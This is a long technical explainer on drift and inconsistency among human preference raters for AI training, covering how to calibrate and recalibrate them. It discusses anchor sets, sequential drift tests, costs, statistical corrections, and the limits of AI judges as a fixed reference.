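|---|---|---|---|
| A is more accurate, equally concise | 73% | 67% | 62% |
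| A is more concise, equally accurate | 62% | 69% | 56% |
| A is more accurate, B more concise | 62% | 47.5% | 56% |

Inconsistency pulls every preference rate towards 50% but never past it. A reward model trained on those labels would still rank the answers in the original order, with smaller gaps between their scores. A change in how a rater weighs the criteria raises some rates, lowers others and can reverse the order. Seeded pairs that differ only in accuracy cannot distinguish the two problems, because both make the rater's results worse.

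Many labelling interfaces also let raters call a tie or say that one answer is much better. Suppose a rater with a d of 0.5 calls a tie whenever the difference feels smaller than 0.3. The rater picks A 55% of the time, picks B 31% of the time and calls a tie 14% of the time. If the threshold rises to 0.8, these figures become 43%, 21% and 36%. A's share of the comparisons with a winner rises only from 64% to 67%, but the number of such comparisons falls by about a quarter.

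The threshold for "much better" matters when developers select labels by strength. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* built and tested its reward model on only the 291 pairs with clear preferences. It excluded the rest because returning participants had favoured the same answer again in 74% of comparisons they first called "much better", but in only 59% of those they first called "slightly better". These figures come from 46 and 29 comparisons, so the gap could be due to chance. Under this filter, a rater who starts saying "much better" more often gains influence over the model, even if they still prefer the same answers.

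A habit of favouring whichever answer comes first does not cancel either, but teams can control for it by randomising the order. If the habit adds 0.2 to d when A comes first and subtracts 0.2 when A comes second, the rater picks A 67% of the time in the first case and 57% in the second, which still averages 62%.

### Anchors age as the model improves

An essay programme can keep using old anchor essays as long as students write in much the same way. A labelling team can't use its anchor answers for as long, because its own work changes the answers that raters see. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study of summaries of Reddit posts, describes a cycle in which raters compare summaries from several sources, including the current model, and developers use the choices to train the next version. Raters then compare summaries from that version.

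The study also shows that a measure that works on one model's output can fail on a better model's. ROUGE, an automatic measure of how far a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, agreed with raters on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from an earlier model. On summaries from the model trained with human feedback, it agreed on about 50%, no better than chance. Anchor pairs taken from an old model could become less useful in a similar way, though this evidence comes from an automatic measure, not from raters.

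For example, an early model may make gross factual errors, so in the team's anchor pairs one answer is five units more accurate and the other is one unit more concise. The rater whose weights on accuracy and concision moved from 1.0 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.8 would still pick the agreed winner 94% of the time, down from 99%, which is about one extra mistake on 20 anchor pairs. The newer model rarely makes gross errors, and on its closer pairs the same rater now favours the answer they would previously have rejected. The anchor results suggest that the rater is still calibrated, but they only test large differences in accuracy, which the team now rarely sees.

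Raters can also agree less often as models improve, even if the raters haven't changed. If the typical difference between two answers shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5, two raters who share the same weights will agree 53% of the time instead of 70%.

### When there is no agreed answer

Many pairs of AI answers have no agreed winner, which *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes as a fundamental challenge for quality control.

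Calibration could therefore erase real differences between people. Suppose 60% of users want the shorter of two answers and 40% want the longer one. A calibration meeting settles on the shorter answer, and 95% of labels then favour it. The raters now agree more, but their labels describe users less accurately. A reward model that fits the new labels will also put the two answers' scores about seven times as far apart as the 60/40 split would justify.

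Some evidence suggests that comparisons that raters disagree on are useful in training. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023), a study of summarisation at Google, found that reward models were more accurate and learned different characteristics of quality when the sampled comparisons covered a range of agreement between raters. The study concerned which comparisons to include, not how to train raters, but calibration that removed disagreement would also remove this variety.

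The usual reply is that a team can calibrate raters on some criteria and not on others. Raters can learn to judge correctly whether an answer gives the wrong date or breaks a written safety rule. Tone is a matter of taste, so when two answers are both accurate, the team can record which tone each rater finds more pleasant.

*SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, shows one way to calibrate raters to written rules. Its guidelines define 11 categories of risk. For each one, raters study a clearly safe example, a clearly unsafe one and a borderline one, with explanations. They then label a pilot set independently, discuss their disagreements, and may start the main labelling only if they match the agreed labels at least 80% of the time.

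Preference labelling can borrow from this by asking narrower questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a proposal to collect a separate preference label for each written rule. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) suggests asking raters to describe the problems with a summary. Raters who disagree about which problem is worst may still accept that the problems others found are real.

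Even if every rater agrees on the narrower questions, for example that A is more accurate and B more concise, the developer must still decide how much each criterion should count. But the developer can then set those weights openly, or estimate them from users' choices, instead of using whatever weights the raters happened to have that month.

Some criteria are also hard to classify as matters of rules or of judgement. People's ratings of harm, for example, can be surprisingly unstable, even though harm sounds like a matter of rules.

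### Measured inconsistency in scores

Ghafouri and colleagues examined two public datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. Raters scored AI answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers counted an inconsistency when the same person scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart.

By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, far above the overall 20%, so the raters who contributed most of the pairs must have been much more consistent than the typical rater.

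Some PRISM items were identical, and one person scored the same greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 44 inconsistencies on identical items and judged that 25 involved content about which nobody was likely to have a stable preference. In another 14, people seemed to have formed a view on the spot, depending on what they noticed. The researchers assigned these categories from their own reading of each case.

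PluriHarms contains pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. On three of these pairs, 17% of the scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in the other.

Inconsistent raters also tended to be more lenient. Raters with below-average inconsistency gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased in one direction. The scale could explain part of the link, because a rater who scores almost everything between 90 and 100 has no room for a 15-point gap. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

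They also consider whether the raters were not paying attention, but report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. They also report that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the variation. If so, a team could not easily screen out inconsistent raters when hiring.

These results do not give an error rate for preference labels, because people scored items one at a time. One PRISM rater scored the same answer about a celebrity at 87 and at 54. If that person was equally harsher about everything on the second occasion, the change would not have affected which of two answers they preferred. The analysis did not include a test for a trend over time, so it does not show drift.

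### Is it the items, the raters or the format?

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) provide more direct evidence about comparisons in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, because they used both formats. They had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, with two students judging each pair. The students scored each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and with the items in a new order, chose between the two answers. They had an hour of training, but the researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

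| Agreement between two students | Scoring answers separately | Choosing between them |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa for the score or the strength of preference | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same preferred answer, or both neutral | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa for the preferred answer | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Items with large disagreements | 10% | 13% |

When students scored the answers, the researchers treated the higher-scored answer as the one each student preferred. Students did not agree noticeably more when they compared answers directly, although developers often assume that preferences are more reliable than scores. Removing the effect of how harshly each student scores therefore solves only part of the problem, at least among students with so little guidance.

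Few items were highly disputed in both formats. The overlap between the two sets was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the format and the choice of raters than on the items themselves. A team that drops disputed pairs may therefore be dropping pairs that raters would have agreed on if it had asked the question differently.

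The students' own answers also changed between formats. The answer a student chose matched the one that same student had scored higher, with ties counted as a separate option, only 60% of the time. Two different students making direct choices agreed almost as often. (After allowing for chance and near misses, students did agree with themselves somewhat more than with each other, 0.50 against 0.40.)

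Some of this inconsistency may be ordinary wavering, which the study couldn't measure because no student did the same task twice in the same format. The students' 60% is not far below the 68% from the three-day repeat in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where the format stayed the same. The two studies used different people and answers, but the similar figures suggest that the change of format may not explain all of the inconsistency.

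Raters can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. When they later rated some pairs again in reverse order, every repeat rating was within one point of the original. Agreement between people was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These results are consistent with people applying stable but different standards. However, the consistency test was lenient, since a rater who chose randomly between 3 and 4 would pass it, and the findings may not apply to preference labelling because the raters judged similarity.

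### A proposal for finding drift in preference data

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have an untested hypothesis about strained raters and propose a way to look for the effect in preference data. They expect such raters to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. In the comparison model, strain would increase the weight a rater gives to warmth, which would affect the choice between two answers even if the rater's severity did not change.

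They describe two ways this could happen. Raters might carry over strain from other work, such as labelling violent material for the same vendor, or they might meet distressing prompts while comparing answers. If the strain carries over, a rater's choices should depend on earlier assignments. If it comes from the prompts, those choices should shift within a session as distressing prompts accumulate.

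Shared conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If raters work in groups of n and the correlation between raters in a group is ρ, the effective number of independent raters is the actual number divided by:

1 + (n − 1)ρ

If raters fall into groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much independent information as 48 (1,000 divided by 20.9). The 0.1 is an assumption, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters.

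Their hypothesis would gain support if raters' choices drifted with time on task, especially on emotional prompts, or if many raters changed together around the same event. It would lose support if choices stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and rubric changes. The most direct test would relate each rater's choices to the material that rater has seen, but only developers and their vendors hold the necessary records.

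### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI's early papers describe the problem and some remedies. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, raters judged summaries during training, and the researchers often noticed drops in label quality only after a training run had finished. Raters also preferred summaries that copied sentences from the source, which the researchers had not intended to reward. The paper suggests this happened because copying is easy to check, so raters who concentrated on it could work quickly.

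For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI moved to large batches, trained raters to match the researchers' judgements and monitored their agreement throughout the project. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The main text gives only these single figures, which don't show whether agreement changed over time. In the follow-up, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often gave detailed feedback on a completed task, and the first rater could respond.

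*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, added a screening test for raters. The screened raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for raters from the same vendors who had not taken the test. Screening therefore did not raise agreement, although it may have improved qualities that agreement does not measure, such as sensitivity to harmful content.

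Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe more formal entry requirements for raters. *MENLO* (2025), which evaluates how native-like AI answers sound in 47 languages, gave expert raters live training and a practice test for each criterion. Anyone who scored below 80% against the researchers' answers had to retrain. The practice tests used English examples, so they checked whether raters understood the guidelines but not whether they could judge tone accurately in Polish or Thai.

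*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) aimed to capture differences in preference, so it tested raters on attention and reasoning rather than on whether they picked an agreed winner. A group of raters could leave training only after they had passed at least 85% of attention tests and auditors had rated at least 85% of their written justifications as medium or high quality. In the main phase, raters still had to justify 28% of their choices, and the project removed more than 350 people who failed multiple checks. This comes close to calibrating how carefully raters work without changing what they prefer, although auditors could still favour reasons that resemble their own.

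Smaller projects rely on calibration meetings. For *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters contracted by Salesforce each scored five conversations alone, met to discuss their disagreements, and then scored 209 more. They did not compare conversations with each other. The team kept only informal notes of the meeting's decisions, which would make later departures from them harder to detect.

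In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), graduate students agreed on their criteria in a joint session before scoring and comparing insights drawn from charts. The researchers then looked for cycles, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and asked the rater to redo the affected comparisons. This check suits preference work because it doesn't require an agreed correct rating. But careful raters can produce cycles too. If three answers are equally good and the rater chooses at random in each comparison, a cycle will appear a quarter of the time.

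These reports describe how raters qualified and, in some cases, how supervisors checked their work, but none gives a rater's accuracy or consistency on successive dates after calibration. No published study appears to track preference raters this way. The three-day repeat in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closest, but it involved ten people, one follow-up and no reported calibration.

Developers may have the necessary data. OpenAI's continuous monitoring in 2020 must have produced some dated results. Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the most opaque part of modern post-training, and names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the best public examples released with their methods. But *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports that HelpSteer2, unlike the public dataset MultiPref, has no rater identifiers. The researchers had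 to group HelpSteer2's labels by their index in the data, so they could not be sure which came from the same person.

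## How often should a labelling team recalibrate, and what should it do about drift?

A labelling team can recalibrate on a fixed timetable, such as once a month, or whenever something happens that makes drift more likely. A timetable is easy to plan and can catch changes that nobody suspected. But a rater who returns from leave the day after a monthly session may work for weeks before anyone checks them. Recalibrating in response to events focuses effort on the times when drift is most likely, but misses drift that has no obvious cause.

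Some of the usual triggers have much better evidence behind them than others:

| Trigger | Evidence from other fields | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A rater's first days | Classroom observers drifted most in their first days | How many days to watch closely |
| A return after a break | Finn and colleagues found GRE raters less accurate after longer gaps | How long a gap is safe |
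| A changed guideline | Auditors changed 60% of clinicians' billing codes in the first months of new rules | How soon to test again |
| A new model or task | Almost none that measures raters directly | Nearly everything |
| A fall on seeded items | Essay programmes routinely act on one | How large a fall should count |

There is less evidence for any particular timetable. The three-day result from Wendler and colleagues suggests that experienced essay raters don't need daily tests, but it doesn't show how long they can go between tests. It is probably safest to put everyone on a timetable and add checks when a trigger occurs.

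A team may also want to check for drift at the start of each new batch. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, two people marked which examples they found annoying. One of them marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, but a monthly average would have made the change look gradual. Because the items came in random order, the jump affected all groups of papers alike, so comparisons between groups were safer than the overall rate.

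Triggers also depend on good records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the preference data available to researchers usually lack information about breaks and workload. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, widely used datasets also lack the repeated items or timing data needed to check whether raters are stable. With very little extra work, a team can store the rater, date, guideline version and model version with every label.

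### When a fall on seeded items should count

If a team tests its raters every week, some accurate raters will eventually score badly by chance. Flagging anyone with 15 or fewer correct answers out of 20 would wrongly flag about 4% of raters who are still 90% accurate on each test. In a team of 40 such raters, that is one or two false alarms a week, and over 26 weeks about two-thirds of them would be flagged at least once.

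In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured a similar problem in software that monitors AI judges (language models that score or compare answers). A common method, which repeats an ordinary significance test every time a new result arrives, raised false alarms on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative stays valid however often someone looks at it. A simple version for a rater with a 90% baseline starts with an evidence score of 1. Each correct answer multiplies the score by 0.9 and each mistake multiplies it by 1.9. If the rater is still 90% accurate, the multiplier averages exactly 1, and the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A rater who has fallen to 80% will typically reach 20 after about 70 items, or three to four weeks at 20 items a week. (A long good record pushes the score towards zero, so the team has to restart it now and then, and the 5%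 limit applies to each restart separately.)

After one bad week, it therefore makes sense to give the rater more seeded items before deciding anything else.

Checks that use easy items can also miss drift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* examines image-labelling sessions that included ten attention checks. It selects three workers whose accuracy changed during the session. The two whose accuracy changed more gradually passed the checks.

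### Is a monthly test of 20 to 50 anchors enough?

tianpan.co's *The Annotator Calibration Gap* advises teams to keep 20 to 50 frozen anchor examples and have every rater score them at a fixed interval, typically monthly. The set should include clear cases but concentrate on borderline ones that have caused disagreement. Raters know which items are anchors, and the team reviews the agreed answers every quarter.

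Twenty items are too few for judging an individual rater, as the earlier calculation showed, but 50 do noticeably better:

| | 20 anchors | 50 anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor investigates at | 15 or fewer correct | 41 or fewer correct |
| False alarms among raters still at 90% | 4% | 6% |
| Raters caught after falling to 80% | 37% | 69% |

For a team of 40, even 20 anchors can reveal a team-wide fall in performance. Using the same anchors each month helps because an item that confuses many raters one month will probably confuse them again the next, so it has little effect on the comparison between months.

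No study specifically supports testing raters once a month. A monthly test would come too late for new raters if they drift as quickly as the classroom observers did. It looks more reasonable for established raters, since estimates of clinical examiners' severity stayed useful for one or two months.

Showing raters which items are anchors is good for teaching, because they can discuss their mistakes. But observers in several experiments became less accurate when they thought nobody was checking, so a team that wants to know how raters normally work also needs hidden anchors.

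tianpan.co also suggests giving raters the same item four weeks apart. Stable raters should agree with themselves at around 0.85 or higher, it claims, while those who have drifted score around 0.6. It cites no study for these figures, and they look unreliable as a general test if they mean the share of identical answers. In the study of annoying phrases, one rater repeated 61 of 80 labels, or 76%, although the share of items they called annoying was flat after the first fifth of the work. The three-day repeat with AI answers came out lower still, at 68%.

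When a labelling team changes an agreed answer, it should record a new version of the rubric and stop comparing results from before and after the change. This advice is consistent with experience in medical coding.

### Keeping the anchor set current

An anchor set needs a frozen part for tracking change and a renewed part that resembles current work. A special set of anchors alone can exaggerate or understate how much the scoring of ordinary work has changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of several AI judges scored machine-learning research proposals. One new version looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on a wider set of proposals. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the shift was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the wider set. The same problem could occur with human raters.

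For example, a team of 40 raters could keep 120 frozen pairs. Each month, every rater would judge 12 of them, plus eight recent pairs for which experts have independently agreed on answers. The team would judge each frozen pair four times a month, but no rater would see the same one twice within ten months.

The two parts are most useful together:

| Accuracy on frozen pairs | Accuracy on recent pairs | What to suspect |
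|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The raters have drifted |
| Steady | Falls | The new answers are harder, the guideline does not cover them, or drift shows only on close pairs |
| Falls | Steady | The experts have drifted along with the raters |

In the last case, the experts should relabel some frozen pairs without seeing the old answers.

The frozen pairs also become outdated as models improve. When the team replaces some of them, it should use the old and new pairs side by side for a month or two. If raters score 92% on the old pairs and 87% on the new ones in the same month, the new pairs are harder, and the drop in the average after the switch doesn't mean anyone has drifted.

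To keep raters from recognising hidden test pairs, the team can swap the order of the two answers and remove model names, dates and other clues. It should stop using a pair as a test once it has discussed that pair in a meeting. Raters who answer the hidden pairs unusually quickly, or do much better on them than on unfamiliar pairs of similar difficulty, may be remembering the answers.

### Running a calibration meeting

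In a one-hour meeting, raters could spend the first 20 minutes judging four pairs alone, recording a choice and a reason for each. The group can then discuss each pair for about ten minutes. Raters explain their reasons, citing the part of the guideline they relied on, before the facilitator reveals the agreed answer.

The last step is a written ruling. For example, if one answer gives a correct dose for a common painkiller and the other gives the same dose with three paragraphs of warnings, the ruling might be that a warning relevant to the question counts in an answer's favour but repeated general warnings do not. The person responsible for the guideline adds the date, the pair of answers and the reason. If raters disagree only about which tone is more pleasant, the ruling can be that they should follow their own preference.

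Raters can end up applying different rules when nobody records a ruling. tianpan.co describes a senior rater settling a difficult case in a chat, after which only the people who saw the message follow the new rule. A newcomer who reads the original guideline correctly will then seem to be making mistakes. This is a practitioner's account, not a measured result. NAEP's supervisors keep a record of scoring decisions for later years, which would prevent the problem.

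Most people stay silent in a discussion among 40, so a team of that size may prefer four groups of ten. One person should then check that the groups' rulings agree.

### What recalibration costs

If 40 raters each judge 20 anchors at five minutes apiece, the test uses about 67 hours. A one-hour meeting for everyone uses 40. The team works 1,400 rater-hours a week, or 35 hours each:

| | Hours per session | Share of working time if weekly | Share if monthly |
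|---|---|---|---|
| 20 anchors | 67 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| One-hour meeting | 40 | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Both | 107 | 7.6% | 1.8% |

These figures leave out the experts who choose the anchors and agree on the answers.

Weekly sessions cost over four times as much as monthly ones, but they reduce the number of labels that drift can affect before the next check. At five minutes a label, the team produces 16,800 labels a week. If everyone drifts the day after a check, the team could apply the new standard to up to 16,800 labels before the next weekly check, or about 73,000 before the next monthly one.

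By spreading out the anchor items, a team can get results every week in roughly the time that monthly calibration takes. Five seeded items per rater each week, plus a monthly meeting, would take just under 2% of working time. That would give the team 200 dated results a week, enough to notice a shared fall of about six percentage points if errors are mostly independent. New raters and those returning from a long break could do 20 items in their first week.

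### Choosing a response

The response should depend on what has changed and on how many labels it has already affected.

| What the team finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A rater misunderstands a rule | Retrain the rater |
| Accuracy is very low, or retraining has failed | Pause the rater |
| The fall has a known start date, and the labels matter | Relabel the affected period |
| A bias in scores is steady and measurable | Correct the scores statistically |
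| Raters reject an agreed answer for a good reason | Change the guideline |

Retraining suits a rater who gives the wrong reason for a choice. It is unlikely to help one who does well on open anchors and badly on hidden ones, because that rater already knows the rule and may benefit more from a lighter workload or closer supervision. Either way, the team should measure the result on new items and allow for regression to the mean.

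Pausing a rater protects future labels immediately, but this team loses 35 hours of work for each week of the pause. One moderately bad test is not a good enough reason to pause someone. An extreme result is, because a rater who is still 90% accurate would get 12 or fewer items right out of 20 less than once in 2,000 tests.

Relabelling corrects past work, but it also changes labels that drift did not affect. Bradlow and Wainer (1996), in *On the Consequences of Some Test Rescoring Policies*, make this point about subjectively scored tests. Any rescoring changes some candidates' scores, and how many pass-or-fail decisions change depends partly on how reliable the scoring is. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If a similar team had different raters relabel a month's work, about 27% of the labels would change even if nobody had drifted.

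To check for drift, the team can relabel a random sample from the suspect month and another from a month before the suspected drift. If 27% of labels change in the earlier sample and 37% in the later one, the ten-point difference is the evidence of drift. Relabelling only the choices that look wrong would introduce a new bias, as happens when hospitals recheck only the records whose payment seems too low.

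If several raters independently reject the agreed answer for a pair, the cause could be shared drift or a mistake in the guideline. People who haven't worked with the team can help tell which by judging the pair and explaining their choice. If they side with the raters, the team should change the guideline, record the date and relabel a sample of earlier pairs under the new rule, so that it can compare labels from before and after the change.

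### Correcting scores instead of raters

The case for statistical correction goes back to an experiment at ETS. In *Calibration of Essay Readers*, Braun (1986) measured how different sources of variation contributed to unreliable scores during live scoring. The experiment assigned essays in a planned, partly balanced pattern, so the effects could be separated without raters scoring the same paper several times. Braun also estimated how much adjusting for the systematic differences would improve reliability. Correction looked cost-effective compared with paying for more readings of each essay.

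Suppose, for example, that the error in a single reading has a variance of 0.20, of which 0.04 comes from systematic differences between raters and days and 0.16 from everything else. Correcting the systematic differences perfectly would reduce the variance to 0.16. To achieve the same average reduction with extra readings, the programme would have to pay for an independent second reading of 40% of the essays.

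Braun and Wainer (1989), in *Making Essay Test Scores Fairer With Statistics*, describe the aim as grades that depend less on who read each essay and when. A correction that gives each rater one severity for a whole project accounts for who did the rating but not when, so it cannot remove drift. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises existing models for assuming that a rater's severity and consistency do not depend on the order of the work.

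Correction also needs enough data from each rater. Longford (1996), in *Adjustment for Reader Rating Behavior in the Test of Written English*, found that adjustment reduced error for all essays except those scored by raters with small workloads. That result assumes the programme did not give some raters better essays than others.

Adjusting scores for a rater's severity can't correct random mistakes. Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang (1996), in *Reliability of Advanced Placement Examinations*, report that inconsistency appears to be a much greater problem than severity in those exams. A team with inconsistent raters would gain more from better rules or additional labels than from adjusting scores for severity.

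*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) gives the strongest argument for leaving raters as they are. It argues that raters need not agree as long as each one interprets the questions consistently, because the model can then account for each rater's severity. This supports accepting stable differences between raters, but a rater who drifts is no longer consistent, so drift still requires a new severity estimate for each period.

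In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) used a many-facet Rasch model to correct for rater effects in the scores that 15 raters gave AI summaries on seven-point scales. By raw average, the T5 model ranked above the models trained with human feedback. After correction, two of the human-feedback models ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Correction can therefore change a conclusion that developers care about. However, nobody knows the true ranking, and because the researchers fitted the Rasch model separately for each system, the corrected ranking also depends on whether the separate scales are comparable.

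They also suggest flagging the most extreme 5% of raters on each measure. This is a convenient way to choose whom to examine, but it flags about two people in a team of 40 whether everyone is accurate or everyone has drifted.

Preference labels need a different kind of correction, because a rater's severity cancels out when they compare two answers. The model would have to estimate how much each rater favours, say, longer or warmer answers in each period, and Braun's results do not show that this would work.

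### Can an AI judge serve as a fixed reference?

Fatigue doesn't affect an AI judge, and a team can use the same version to judge answers from January and June. Automated essay scorers have the same advantages, though their standard comes from the people whose scores they were trained on. If the judge stays the same, a change in how often raters agree with it might reveal rater drift.

LLM judges differ from each other far more than trained human raters do. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays. Their average scores spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although their correlations with human scores were similar (0.47 to 0.56). On four sets of English essays, the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

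Replacing a judge with a newer version can also move the standard overnight. Sunkavalli measured these changes in the average score, where a minus sign means that the newer version is stricter:

| Change of judge | Shift in points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

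Rescoring 20 anchor essays with both versions would usually have caught four of the five changes, while the smallest change needed about 100 essays. Twenty can be enough here because a score difference in points carries more information than a right or wrong answer. Matching each judge's average to human scores on 100 essays reduced its typical error only from 191 points to 160, because the judges' scores for particular essays still differed from the human ones. The study is a preprint by one researcher, and its human scores came from essay-correction websites, so they are an imperfect standard.

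Zhang and Yang found that newer AI judges are not reliably stricter, and distinguish three kinds of change. If a new version scores everything higher or lower, the team can adjust the scores. If it ranks items differently, the team has to rescore the old items. If its scores no longer separate good work from bad, the team should not use it. After one update, a Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score while still writing specific comments on each.

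These studies concern scores, but comparisons have problems too. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight AI judges, mostly on pairs of answers. The newest MiniMax model in their test changed 14.7% of its verdicts on one benchmark when they swapped the order of the answers. Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict barely helped, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. The weakest judge's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Mixing different models did not make their errors independent either, so a panel of AI judges can agree and be wrong, as can a labelling team whose members have drifted in the same direction.

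Training can reduce some of these biases. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained judges to predict what share of people would prefer each answer, which made their verdicts less dependent on answer order. However, the training labels came from a Gemini model playing different personas, so the judges learned to match simulated people.

The best way to detect a changed judge, as with a changed rater, is to have it regularly rescore a frozen set of human-labelled items, as Li does. A worse product cannot affect those items, so only a change in the judge can move their scores. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another, this method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

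Comparing raters' labels with an unchanged judge's verdicts is not enough to show whether the raters have drifted. If agreement falls from 75% of pairs in January to 68% in June, the raters may have changed, or the judge may be less accurate on the newer answers. To check, the team can ask its current raters to relabel some January pairs without seeing the old labels. If the new labels match the judge's January verdicts 75% of the time, the newer answers are the more likely cause, but if they match only 68% of the time, the raters have probably changed.

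A team may also lose access to its judge. One provider withdrew a model partway through Sunkavalli's study, before the model had scored the English essays. Teams that use an outside provider's judge therefore need to keep human-labelled anchors so they can check its replacement.
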